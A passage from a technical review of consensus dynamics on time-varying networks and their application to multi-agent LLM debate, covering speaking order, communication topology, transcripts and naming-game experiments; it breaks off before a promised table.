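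In three of the six data sets, making ties last longer sometimes slowed agreement. The records also showed sudden jumps towards agreement, which depended on how well the contacts at that moment linked those who still disagreed rather than on the number of contacts.

### Paths that carry on and paths that turn back

The order of contacts can speed agreement up or slow it down, which random walks show most clearly. If a walker moves from agent i to agent j with probability equal to the weight i gives j, then for a walker starting at i, the expected initial opinion of the agent it reaches after t steps equals i's opinion after t rounds of DeGroot averaging. The agents agree once the probability of the walker being at each agent no longer depends on where it started. When contacts change from round to round, the walker has to take the rounds from last to first, because it is tracing an opinion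 back to its source. If contacts are two-way and equally weighted, reversing a repeated sequence of contacts doesn't change the long-run rate of agreement.

*Causality-Driven Slow-Down and Speed-Up of Diffusion in Non-Markovian Temporal Networks* (Scholtes, Wider and colleagues, 2014) bases its method on two-step paths. A two-step path from A through B to C exists only if A's contact with B comes before B's contact with C and the gap between them is short enough. The aggregate network shows both links but not whether anything could pass along them from A to C.

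Scholtes and colleagues compared two random walks. The first chooses each step in proportion to how often each link occurs in the aggregate network. The second moves two steps at a time, choosing two-step paths in proportion to their frequency in the data. Both walks use any given link equally often, so any difference in speed comes from which contacts follow which. They divided the number of steps the second walk needs to settle into its long-run distribution by the number the first needs. They also predicted this ratio from the second eigenvalues of matrices whose states are links instead of agents. The prediction, ln|λ̃₂|/ln|λ₂|, is the ratio of the two halving times, with λ̃₂ belonging to the walk that ignores order.

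| Data | Nodes | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| University campus, phone proximity | 64 people | 7.68 | 7.77 |
| Hospital, badge contacts | 75 people | 5.63 | 5.75 |
| Company e-mail | 167 people | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Ant colony, antenna contacts | 89 ants | 2.11 | 2.05 |
| US flights | 116 airports | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| London Tube | 309 stations | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The order of contacts slowed mixing in all four records of contacts between people or animals. The two speed-ups, including the fourfold one on the Tube, come from records of passengers' itineraries. Someone crossing London turns back at the next station far less often than a random walker on the Tube map would. On the campus, mixing probably slows because two people who have just been near each other are often near each other again a few minutes later, so the path returns to where it began.

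The campus figure does not show that averaging there would take 7.68 times as long. Scholtes and colleagues counted a campus path only if the second contact came within five minutes of the first, whereas an averaging agent keeps its opinion until its next contact, however late that is. Their walkers also have to move at every step, while an averaging agent keeps some weight on its own opinion. Li and Dankowicz's test is more direct evidence about averaging. They found that rearranging contacts within people's stays had little effect.

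Scholtes and colleagues show that the order of contacts alone can speed up or slow down mixing. In a model with two communities of 50 agents, they changed the order of contacts but kept the number on every link the same. Mixing slowed when paths from one community into the other were rarer than expected by chance, and became faster than the aggregate network predicts when they were more common. The faster mixing offset some of the delay caused by the division into communities.

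### Meetings of more than two

Contacts often involve a whole group. *Consensus dynamics on temporal hypergraphs* (Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub, 2021) extends the eigenvalue map to meetings of d agents. The map keeps the same form, but α(τ) becomes (1 − e^(−dτ))/d because everyone in the meeting influences everyone else. Random group meetings again lead to agreement more slowly than the always-on version.

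The paper also considers three-way influence, in which each agent responds to every pair of others in the meeting. With linear averaging, this makes a meeting of d agents d − 2 times as strong. For the same always-on rate, three-way meetings are therefore slower than pairwise ones whenever d is more than 3. For meetings of four agents that last one unit of time, with an always-on rate of 1, the rate falls to 0.28 with pairwise influence and to 0.13 with three-way influence. As with long contacts, this happens because agents in a stronger meeting resolve their disagreement sooner and the rest of the meeting is idle.

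In these linear models, the order of meetings affects only the speed of agreement, since every meeting preserves the average opinion. Order can also affect the final opinion if agents respond more to people who agree with each other. Neuhäuser and colleagues simulated two parties of ten agents, one starting with opinion 1 and the other with opinion 0, with 20 three-person meetings across party lines. Each party had the majority in ten of the meetings. Two members with matching opinions strongly influenced the third, while two who disagreed had almost no influence.

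The final consensus moved towards 1 when the meetings with a majority from the first party came first, and towards 0 when the other party's came first. In the early meetings, two members who agree win over the lone opponent and hardly move themselves, so the party whose majorities come later has already had some of its members shift by then. The advantage of meeting first shrinks as the early meetings get shorter, and it disappears with linear averaging.

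### Contacts that last too long

In the voter model, each agent is equally likely in each round to keep its opinion or copy a randomly chosen neighbour's. An agent's chance of holding a given opinion then follows DeGroot averaging, but full consensus takes longer because an agent that copies adopts its neighbour's whole opinion instead of moving partway towards it.

In *Temporal Conductance and Bounds on the Voter Model for Dynamic Networks*, Rocha Avila, Dell and Lapinskas (2026) prove bounds on consensus time in this model when contacts change. Ordinary conductance measures how free a graph is of bottlenecks. It is the smallest share of a set's link-ends that lead outside the set, among all sets of agents with no more than half of the graph's link-ends. Conductance is zero in any round whose graph is disconnected, which is always the case when agents meet in separate pairs.

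Temporal conductance, Φ, looks at a window of Δ rounds instead. Each set needs only one good round in every such window, and different sets can have theirs at different times. If φ is the share every set is sure to reach, Φ is the largest value of φ/Δ over all window lengths. With probability at least one half, the group reaches consensus within a constant times

m/(d_min Φ)

rounds, where m is the number of links in a round and d_min is the fewest contacts any agent has. Each agent must have the same number of contacts in every round, though different agents can have different numbers. Without that condition consensus can take exponentially long.

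If n agents pair off at random each round, no round's graph is connected, yet Φ stays above a fixed value with high probability and the time to consensus grows only in proportion to n. Consensus can take much longer if the agents form a ring and alternate between their two neighbours, spending T rounds with each. If half the ring starts with each opinion and T is at least (log n)², it can take on the order of Tn² rounds. Each boundary between the two opinions moves by at most about one place in each block of T rounds, because once a pair agrees, neither agent changes its opinion until they switch partners.

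Rocha Avila and colleagues proved that there is no better bound in general when sets are well connected on average over a window instead of in just one round, though they had expected one. In the ring, a boundary pair can stay linked for thousands of rounds with no further effect after the first few.

### Which sequences are fast

In pairwise averaging, if two agents differ by d and each moves a fraction α of the way towards the other, the group's total squared disagreement falls by 2α(1 − α)d². If both move to the midpoint, it falls by d²/2. A contact therefore reduces disagreement more when the two agents are further apart, and the order of earlier contacts determines how far apart they are.

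| Speeds agreement up | Slows it down |
|---|---|
| An agent's next contact is with someone new | The same two agents meet again before either has met anyone else |
| Partners change once they agree | Partners stay together after they agree |
| Opinions from one cluster travel on into another | Paths between clusters turn back |
| Everyone takes part from start to finish | Agents join late or leave early |
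| Contacts are spread over many pairs | A few pairs have most of the contacts, or one agent has hardly any |

Irregular gaps between contacts belong in neither column on the present evidence.

When the full sequence of contacts is known, the effect of timing can be calculated instead of guessed from these features. The calculation multiplies the weight matrices in the order the contacts happened and compares the product with the time-averaged matrix applied for the same number of rounds. If agents move only slightly at each contact, the two results nearly match. For example, with three agents that each move 9% of the gap per contact, one pass through both links leaves 90.6% of the slowest-shrinking disagreement, and two applications of the time-averaged matrix leave 91.2%.

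## Debate procedures as timed graphs

A debate procedure for LLM agents fixes which agents read which others and when, so a sequence of weight matrices can describe it just as it describes human contacts. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 papers, similarly separates the links a procedure permits from the links it uses at each step. In 72% of the 151 debate designs in these papers, every agent can read every other, and in 89% the permitted links never change. Agents answer simultaneously in 47% of the designs and in turn in 42%. When agents answer in turn, the graph varies over time even if the permitted links are fixed, because only one agent revises at each step.

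### Everyone reads everyone

In the basic form of multi-agent debate, all n agents revise at once after reading one another's latest answers. Let each agent give weight a to its own opinion and split the rest equally, so that each peer gets (1 − a)/(n − 1). Any two agents give the same weight to everyone else, so those terms cancel in the difference between their new opinions. Every gap between two agents is therefore multiplied in each round by

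λ₂ = a − (1 − a)/(n − 1).

This holds exactly from the first round, and the group's average opinion doesn't move.

With n = 5 and a = 0.6, the gap between any two agents' estimates halves each round. Suppose three of the five agents checking a program put the probability that it works at 0.9 and two put it at 0.2. After one round the two groups hold 0.76 and 0.41, and after two rounds 0.69 and 0.515. All five estimates are now above 0.5, so all five agents call the program correct. Averaging alone is enough to explain agreement this fast.

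That conclusion depends on a. If a is 0.9, the halving time is 5.2 rounds and the same five agents need ten rounds to give matching verdicts. Some LLM agents do seem to give their own answers that much weight. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that across six settings, 92.2% to 96.6% of agents finished a debate with the option they started with. Those figures aren't estimates of a, since agents who agreed from the start had nothing to change, and an agent can become less sure of an option without dropping it. But they mean nobody can call a group's agreement unusually fast without first measuring how much weight its members give their own answers.

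Agents that give no weight to their own previous answers can cycle, as in Wolitzky's periodic network. Two agents that each adopt the other's answer will swap answers forever if they reply simultaneously. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between LLM agents, lists the underlying weakness of simultaneous talk, which is that agents may be reasoning from outdated statements.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) detects premature collapse by dividing the largest one-round fall in the spread of opinions by the total fall. For a five-round debate, the formula gives a ratio of 53% under plain averaging with λ₂ = 0.5, and 100% if each agent weights all five opinions equally. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of conformity in a group where every agent reads all the others.

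### Speaking in turn

Now let three agents with opinions 0, 0 and 1 speak in order, each taking the plain mean of all three current opinions.

| After | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 speaks | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 speaks | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1 |
| Agent 3 speaks | 1/3 | 4/9 | 16/27 |
| Second pass | 0.457 | 0.498 | 0.516 |

The opinions approach 1/2. If the agents had revised simultaneously, all three would have held 1/3 after one round.

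The limit is (x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃)/6, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the starting opinions and the weights 1, 2 and 3 are the agents' places in the queue. When agent 1 speaks, it moves to the back of the queue, so its weight rises from 1 to 3 and each of the others drops by 1. Its new opinion is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, so the weighted sum becomes (x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6, which equals its previous value. The same happens at every turn, so the sum stays at its starting value of 1/2.

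The last speaker therefore has three times the first speaker's influence. Agent 1 replaces its opening opinion before anyone else has used it, while both other agents use agent 3's opening opinion before agent 3 replaces it. The imbalance is smaller when agents mostly keep their own views. In general, the first speaker's influence equals the last speaker's multiplied by a, so with five agents and a = 0.6, the first speaker has 15% of the influence and the last has 25%.

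Taking turns also slows agreement here. In the long run, each pass leaves about 19% of the disagreement, while a simultaneous round leaves none. With three agents and a = 0.6, a pass leaves 46% and a simultaneous round leaves 40%. Taking turns is faster only when agents give too little weight to their own answers. For instance, the two agents that swapped answers forever agree as soon as one speaks before the other.

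All of this assumes that everyone has an opinion on the table before the first turn. In many LLM debates they don't, and agent 2 reads agent 1's answer before giving any answer of its own. Suppose each agent has a private opinion and, on its first turn, averages it equally with the statements it has read. The first three statements are then

x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x₁/2 + x₂/6 + x₃/3.

If the agents continue in turn as before, the final weights are 7/12, 3/12 and 2/12, and the first speaker now has the most influence. So averaging can favour either the first or the last speaker, depending on whether agents commit to an answer before they read the others' answers.

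### What a transcript adds

In DeGroot averaging, the next opinions depend only on the current ones. But many debates keep a transcript, so a statement stays visible even after the agent that made it has abandoned it. In *When Order Matters*, each agent reads all the earlier messages. In *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), where agents infer unstated product attributes from pictures and text, the messages from each round join the context for the next. The next state in these debates depends on the history x(t), x(t−1), …, x(0), so the timed graph needs links from earlier versions of each agent as well as from the current one.

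How much this matters depends on how agents weight old statements. For example, the same five agents with a = 0.6 could apply their usual weights to the average of all past rounds instead of only the latest round.

| Round | Disagreement left, latest answers only | Disagreement left, whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 27.3% |

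The group with the transcript has no fixed halving time. Eventually, it needs about four times as many rounds as it has already run to halve its disagreement again.

A transcript can also speed up agreement. Suppose that on each later turn, the three agents who began without a shared set of opinions state the plain mean of every statement so far. Adding the mean of a list to the list leaves the mean unchanged, so every statement from the fourth onwards is the same. The final weights are 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9, so the first speaker has even more influence than before. These are two extreme cases, and a real model may well give recent messages more weight than old ones.

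### Do first or last speakers gain?

*When Order Matters*, by Xu, Hooi and Qiao, gives the clearest measurement of how speaking order affects a debate. They grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, in ten combinations, and ran four-round debates on 798 multiple-choice questions. The strong agent spoke either first or last. They measured its influence by taking the questions that the strong and weak models had answered differently on their own, and counting how often the debate ended on the strong model's answer rather than the weak one's.

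| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's answer prevails | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of the final majority | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first was an advantage, as the calculation for agents who haven't committed predicts, but the effect was smaller than plain averaging implies. Under plain averaging, a last speaker with a sixth of the weight should almost never beat two agents who agree, yet the strong agent won more than half the time when it spoke last. The quality of its reasoning presumably helped. Its disadvantage from speaking last also shrank by about 0.4 points of influence for each extra point of accuracy it had over the weak model.

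One debate, about how engineers choose the dimensions of a shaft key, shows how a group can miss a correct answer when the strong agent speaks last. Alone, the strong agent answered correctly. Speaking after two weak agents who were wrong, it immediately gave their answer, and the correct one never entered the discussion. When Xu and colleagues instructed it to challenge the others and resist changing its mind, it kept the right answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the second round. Across all the debates with the strong agent last, that instruction raised its influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6. Telling it to be accommodating lowered its influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1. In the model's terms, the instructions act like changes to a.

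*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite, that agents placed later have more influence. "Later" here refers to where an answer appears in the prompt, because the agents answer independently and then revise simultaneously. With ten agents and one round of debate, putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on logical deduction from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.2% to 64.0% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The stronger qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%.

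Using that arrangement requires already knowing the answers. Zhang and colleagues' usable version puts the answer with the most support last, and it produced smaller gains on the same task, with 2.0 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. They also report that placing 20 opposing answers after 40 could produce a 50% change in the outcome, though they tested this on only three selected questions.

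The two results are compatible. Position in the prompt changes the weights on a graph that otherwise stays the same, and if every agent sees the answers in the same order, they all give more weight to the same peers. Speaking order changes what the later agents say. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the last speaker's message had less influence even though it was the most recent when the next round began, so being heard before the others had committed to an answer evidently mattered more than being recent.

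The first speaker's advantage may not last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did, mostly in the opening statements and first rounds. By the closing remarks, whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started made little difference. The effect may fade more slowly in other debates, such as those on science questions, where agents have no party role to return to.

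Some evidence suggests that taking turns also makes messages less informative. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) has agents play Mafia, a game in which a majority tries to identify a hidden minority, and concludes that simultaneous messages remained informative while turn-taking spread imitation. The study used only one model.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found no significant effect from changing the order of topics, which were the characters in a logic puzzle. The agents had all proposed full solutions independently before the discussion, so the result gives little evidence about who should speak first.

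### Leaders, neighbours and pairs

Other procedures use fewer links. The table compares five agents that each take the plain mean of their own opinion and whatever they read.

| Procedure | Answers read per round | Disagreement left per round | Influence on the final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone, simultaneously | 20 | 0% | equal |
| Everyone reads everyone, in turn | 20 | 16% | 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5 by speaking order |
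| Leader reads four supporters, who read only the leader | 8 | 50% | leader 38%, supporters 15% each |
| Ring, each reads two neighbours | 10 | 54% | equal |
| One random pair meets | 2 | 87% | equal on average |

The figures are long-run rates. The one for random pairs is a root mean square over many runs, and the speaking-in-turn row is for the case where all opinions are visible at the start. Experiments where agents have to settle on a shared name also use random pairs, but those experiments belong with the measurements of speed.

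When links run both ways and agents weight everything they read equally, an agent's influence is proportional to one plus its number of links. This may help explain why *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) found that groups did better when the stronger models had the better-connected positions. It also found that sparse debates matched or beat fully connected ones with much less computation.

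#### A leader that asks for help

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, designed a leader-supporter debate called LASE. The leader first answers alone. If the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest it is confident, the procedure stops. Otherwise a critic reads the answer and responds, and the leader revises. If the leader is still unsure, it consults a supporter in the same way, and then possibly an expert. The leader reads one peer's response at a time, and the final answer is the leader's own, so the time to group agreement can't be measured.

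If agents average opinions, the order of consultation should matter little. When each agent gives equal weight to its own view and what it reads, the leader's original opinion has 56% of the weight after two consultations, the first peer's has 19% and the second's has 25%. When Yoa and colleagues shuffled the order of the supporting agents on a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 86.9% over three runs, compared with 87.2% in the main experiment.

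On the same problems, the paper compares LASE with a single agent, a majority vote over seven independent answers, and a two-round debate between three agents.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash: accuracy | Tokens per problem | GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
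| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

LASE saves many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its lead over voting is four problems out of 500 with one model and two with the other, too small to show that LASE is more accurate. LASE changes both the layout and the decision whether to debate at all. Skipping the debate on easy problems accounts for at least part of the saving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a leader.

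#### Fixed or changing neighbours

If all n agents read each other, each round involves n(n − 1) messages. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) contrasts this with letting each agent read at most k peers, which limits the total to kn per round. For eight agents reading two peers each, that is 16 messages instead of 56.

The choice of those two peers should greatly affect how fast the group agrees. On a fixed ring of eight agents, where each agent weights its own opinion and its neighbours' equally, 80% of the slowest-fading disagreement remains after each round, so it halves every 3.2 rounds. If every agent instead draws two new peers at random each round, about 46% remains (again as a root mean square), and disagreement halves in less than one round.

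*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two layouts using eight copies of GPT-4o-mini on five sets of questions. After 14 rounds, average accuracy was 76.3% on the ring and 76.9% with random peers. Three other models showed no consistent difference either. By round 14, averaging would have removed most of the disagreement in both groups, leaving little room for the layouts to differ. The third round would be a better test, because after two exchanges the ring should still have 65% of its slowest-fading disagreement and the random group about 22%. The paper reports third-round accuracy only for random peers, who reached 77.3% with about a fifth of the tokens used over 14 rounds.

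In some procedures the links depend on the agents' opinions. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared three arrangements over 20 rounds of discussion on 20 policies. In the first, agents read everyone's current answers. In the second, they read messages that others had chosen to send them. In the third, they read only the answers that opposed their own, which they had to rebut or concede. If agents averaged opinions, they would agree fastest in the third arrangement, because all the weight they gave to others would go to those who disagreed with them. With a = 0.6, the gap between two camps would shrink to 20% of its size each round, compared with 50% when five agents all read one another. In the experiment, agents changed 17% of answers when they read everyone's, 15% when they read chosen messages and only 4% when they read just their opponents' answers. The instruction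 to rebut or concede probably made them hold on to their own answers, as the instruction to resist did in Xu and colleagues' debates.

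## Whether the graph predicts how fast LLM groups agree

The halving times above for debate layouts hold only if agents average what they read. Two studies have checked this with real LLM agents, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Yazici and colleagues found that the second eigenvalue predicts how fast a group agrees, while Dhayalkar concluded that the choice of graph hardly matters.

### Halving times with dictated weights

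Yazici and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent to start out for, against or neutral. In each later round, every agent read its own last statement and its neighbours', then wrote a new one. A separate model, gpt-5-nano, scored every statement from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A few groups formed a ring or a fully connected graph. The rest used random directed graphs in which an agent typically read three to seven others.

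The prompts set each agent's weights, so each group had a known weight matrix. "Self-confident" agents were told to give their previous opinion a weight of 80% and "open-minded" agents 60%, with the remainder split equally among their neighbours. The prompts repeated these instructions after every round.

In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the scores started near 0.4 on average and fell exponentially towards about 0.1 (R² = 0.965). Groups on denser graphs agreed faster. To test the eigenvalue formula, Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more discussions in which the self-confident agents' weight varied between 65% and 90%, and counted the rounds until the standard deviation had halved. The average halving times were close to those the formula predicted.

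That result depends on the instructions as well as the graph, because both affect λ₂. In a fully connected group of 20, the halving time is 1.3 rounds if every agent's self-weight is 60% and 2.9 rounds if it is 80%. On a ring where each agent reads two neighbours, the halving times are 35 and 70 rounds. In theory, then, the graph has a very large effect, but raising the self-weight in the prompt from 60% to 80% also roughly doubles the halving time on either graph. The match shows that disagreement shrank about as fast as the dictated weights imply, but not how fast it would shrink if the agents chose their own weights.

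Yazici and colleagues also ran 108 discussions in which the prompts described agents as stubborn or open-minded but did not state their self-weights. The final standard deviation was 0.165, about one step on the scoring scale (0.167), compared with 0.083 when the prompts stated the weights. Calculating a second eigenvalue for the groups without stated weights would require estimating those weights first.

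The match with the formula is also slightly closer than it should be, because the formula describes the long run but the study measured from round 0. With exact averaging on the 20-agent ring, random starting opinions and 60% self-weights, the overall spread would halve within three rounds, although the formula gives 35. (The gap is much smaller on well-connected graphs.) Leftover disagreement slows the halving. A spread that falls from 0.4 towards a floor of 0.1, instead of towards 0, takes 1.6 times as long to halve. The two effects may partly cancel. Multiplying each group's starting scores by its own weight matrix, round by round, would give a better prediction.

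The same weight matrices failed to predict what the groups agreed on. Their predictions of whether a group would end up for, neutral or against were no better than guessing, and the root mean square error was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the only options were for and against, the predictions were right 60% of the time. In another 150 discussions, most agents started on the same side. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, but groups that began against it tended to stay there. Groups discussing veganism drifted the other way, towards favouring it.

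### Credences read from token probabilities

Dhayalkar asked agents how confident they were, as a two-digit percentage, that a claim was true, and read the probability the model assigned to every possible answer. The credence is the expected answer divided by 99. If a model gives "80" a probability of 70% and "70" a probability of 30%, its credence is (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70)/99, or 0.78. Since nothing is sampled, repeating a measurement changes it by less than 0.005. Dhayalkar did not dictate weights or use a second model to score text.

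The study begins with single exchanges, in which the agent sees a chat history where it stated a credence, followed by a message giving another participant's estimate. Dhayalkar combined seven starting credences with seven peer estimates, four wordings of the message and 45 claims, some true, some popular myths and some unsettled. Controls that asked the agent to reconsider without a peer message brought the total to 9,135 measurements per model, or 73,080 across eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

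Suppose an agent at 0.50 hears a peer say 0.80. Averaging requires it to end between the two. An agent that moves to 0.85 has left the range of opinions it saw, and one that moves to 0.45 has moved away from its peer. Updates left the range in 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model. Many of these updates continued a drift that also appeared in the controls. Counting only those against that drift, the share was 38% for the smallest model and 4% to 13% for the others. When the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, agents moved away from their peer in 5% to 24% of exchanges.

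Dhayalkar calls these moves repulsion and correctly points out that no table of non-negative weights on the two opinions can reproduce them. But a third, hidden opinion could also explain them. Suppose the agent at 0.50 gives 70% of its weight to its own last answer, 10% to the peer at 0.80 and 20% to an anchor, a belief from training, at 0.10. It ends at 0.45. The agent is still averaging, and the peer still pulls its answer up, but the hidden anchor pulls it down more.

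Dhayalkar next ran 80 groups per model for eight rounds, each with 12 real agents on a complete, ring, star or small-world graph. Each agent read one neighbour per round. The study replayed the same schedules and starting credences under two update rules. In DeGroot averaging, each agent moves halfway to the neighbour it reads. The "fitted operator" instead looks up the model's measured response to each pair of opinions. Averaging's errors in predicting the next round were 1.3 to 4.1 times as large as the fitted operator's. Among the real agents, the gap between the highest and lowest credence grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model, but it never grew in the averaging replays.

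The largest groups had 10,000 simulated agents, each applying the fitted operator to one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. Dhayalkar varied the graph, the starting average, the claim and the share of agents whose credence never changed, for 1,620 runs per model. Dhayalkar measured the graph by its algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and higher when the graph is harder to cut apart. Connectivity and the average number of contacts explained 0% of the variation in the final average credence.

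### Speed and destination

Averaging also predicts the 0%, since agents with equal influence keep the group's mean where it started on any graph. Even if some agents have far more contacts than others, the consensus will be close to the plain mean of the starting opinions when there are 10,000 of them and they don't depend on position. Under averaging, connectivity determines how many rounds the group needs to agree. A regression of the final mean on connectivity therefore can't show whether the graph predicts speed, and Dhayalkar's analysis of the large groups doesn't include how long they took to agree.

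Other results in the same study do count against averaging. If agents averaged opinions and none refused to change their minds, raising the starting mean by 0.1 should raise the final mean by 0.1, a slope of 1. The stubborn agents in Dhayalkar's runs lower the expected slope to roughly 0.64. The measured slope was close to zero for three models and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. Only Qwen2.5-3B behaved roughly as averaging predicts. But its results also depended on wording. With the same graphs and starting opinions, its groups finished at an average credence of 0.30 when messages sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

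These are failures to predict the final answer, as Yazici and colleagues also found. A small pull shared by all agents can cause them without changing the speed much. Suppose λ₂ is 0.8 and, after averaging, every agent moves 5% of the way towards the same anchor. Gaps between agents shrink to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 of their size each round, so the halving time falls from 3.1 rounds to 2.5. But the starting opinions also lose 5% of their influence every round, and after 80 rounds they determine less than 2% of the final answer. The eigenvalue would still predict the speed fairly well, although the starting opinions would be almost no help in predicting the final answer.

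Neither averaging nor a shared pull towards one point can widen the gap, so in the rounds where it grew, the agents must have responded differently to the same message or at different credences. This matters for speed because the link between the graph and the halving time depends on disagreement shrinking. Still, the count shows how often the gap grew but not by how much, and the gap between the two most extreme agents can widen while the rest move closer together. Yazici and colleagues averaged a standard deviation over many runs, which would smooth out such reversals. The two studies also used different models, and only one told its agents what weights to use.

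So far, the eigenvalue has predicted the speed of agreement only for one model, which was told how to average. Dhayalkar's 640 recorded groups of real agents could settle part of the question. Comparing their halving times on the ring and the complete graph would test whether the graph affects speed when agents aren't told what weights to use.

### Groups that set their own weights

Work on other kinds of opinion suggests that the graph helps if the prediction also includes how the LLM responds to its neighbours. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds over friendly and unfriendly ties. They fitted a model in which neighbours' opinions shift the probability that an agent says yes or no. The fitted model predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure balanced so that copying the last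 opinion scores 50%. A version that replaced the graph with the group's average opinion scored 54% to 74%. The difference was smaller when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions, with scores of 61% to 77% using the graph and 55% to 68% using the average. Part of the graph's value came from the labels on the ties, because the prompts told agents which messages came from sources they tended to disagree with.

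An agent's weights may also change with the number of its contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whether they would share a political post. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. With 20 of 100, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of contacts sharing the post makes the same prediction in both cases, and it mispredicted how far posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Responses measured separately for each number of contacts predicted the spread well. So a weight matrix estimated in a group of five may not apply in a group of fifty.

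The mix of models also affects speed. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of identical models converged faster than mixed ones.

### Naming games

In a naming game, agents try to settle on a shared name without a coordinator. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by about population round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents took a similar number of rounds.

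When randomly paired agents average their values, the speed of agreement also barely depends on group size. In a round of n meetings among n agents, the expected squared disagreement falls to about 37% of its previous value. But letters can't be averaged, so the eigenvalue formula doesn't apply directly. The game also rewards matching, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that such payoffs are known to produce conventions. Agents in a debate have no such reward, unless their training has given them one.

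Groups on the same graph can agree at very different speeds. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) put 150 agents on a fully connected graph, where any two could meet, and varied only the model and its temperature, a setting for how random its output is. Agents could keep several names until they agreed on one. With the model phi3 at a high temperature, agents were down to about one name each within roughly 10,000 meetings. At a low temperature, they still held about 30 names each after 175,000 meetings. Temperature made little difference with a Mistral model. The graph was the same in every run, so it could not have predicted phi3's delay at low temperature.

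In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) varied the graph instead. Running 100,000 live agents would cost too much, so they used tables of choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. Agents chose between two words, such as "she" and "he". For three of the models, consensus came fastest when every agent could meet every other agent and slowest on a random graph where each agent had four contacts. For the fourth model, Llama, the ranking was often different and sometimes reversed.

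These measurements can be roughly compared with averaging. In theory, on a large random graph where each agent has k contacts, the slowest disagreement decays at (k − 2√(k−1))/k times the fully connected rate. The measured slowdowns below are for the model QwQ-32B and eleven word pairs.

| Contacts per agent | Slowdown under averaging | Slowdown measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 times | 1.3 to 12.2 times |
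| 16 | 1.9 times | at most 1.8 times |
| 256 | 1.1 times | at most 1.05 times |

Averaging correctly predicts that the graph's effect nearly vanishes as agents have more contacts. With four contacts each, however, it predicts the same slowdown from the graph whatever words the agents have to choose between, whereas the measured slowdown varied ninefold depending on the words.

The graph occasionally changed the outcome as well as the speed. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won on every graph. With GPT-4o, "she" almost always won in fully connected groups, while "he" usually won when each agent had four fixed contacts. Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus when everyone could meet, but always did with four fixed contacts each. Under averaging, the fully connected groups would have agreed fastest.

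How fast live agents agree also depends on more than the graph. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a ten-letter naming game with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with exactly three neighbours. Some graphs mixed the whole group well, and others divided it into clusters. The table gives the number of meetings before the number of letters in use settled.

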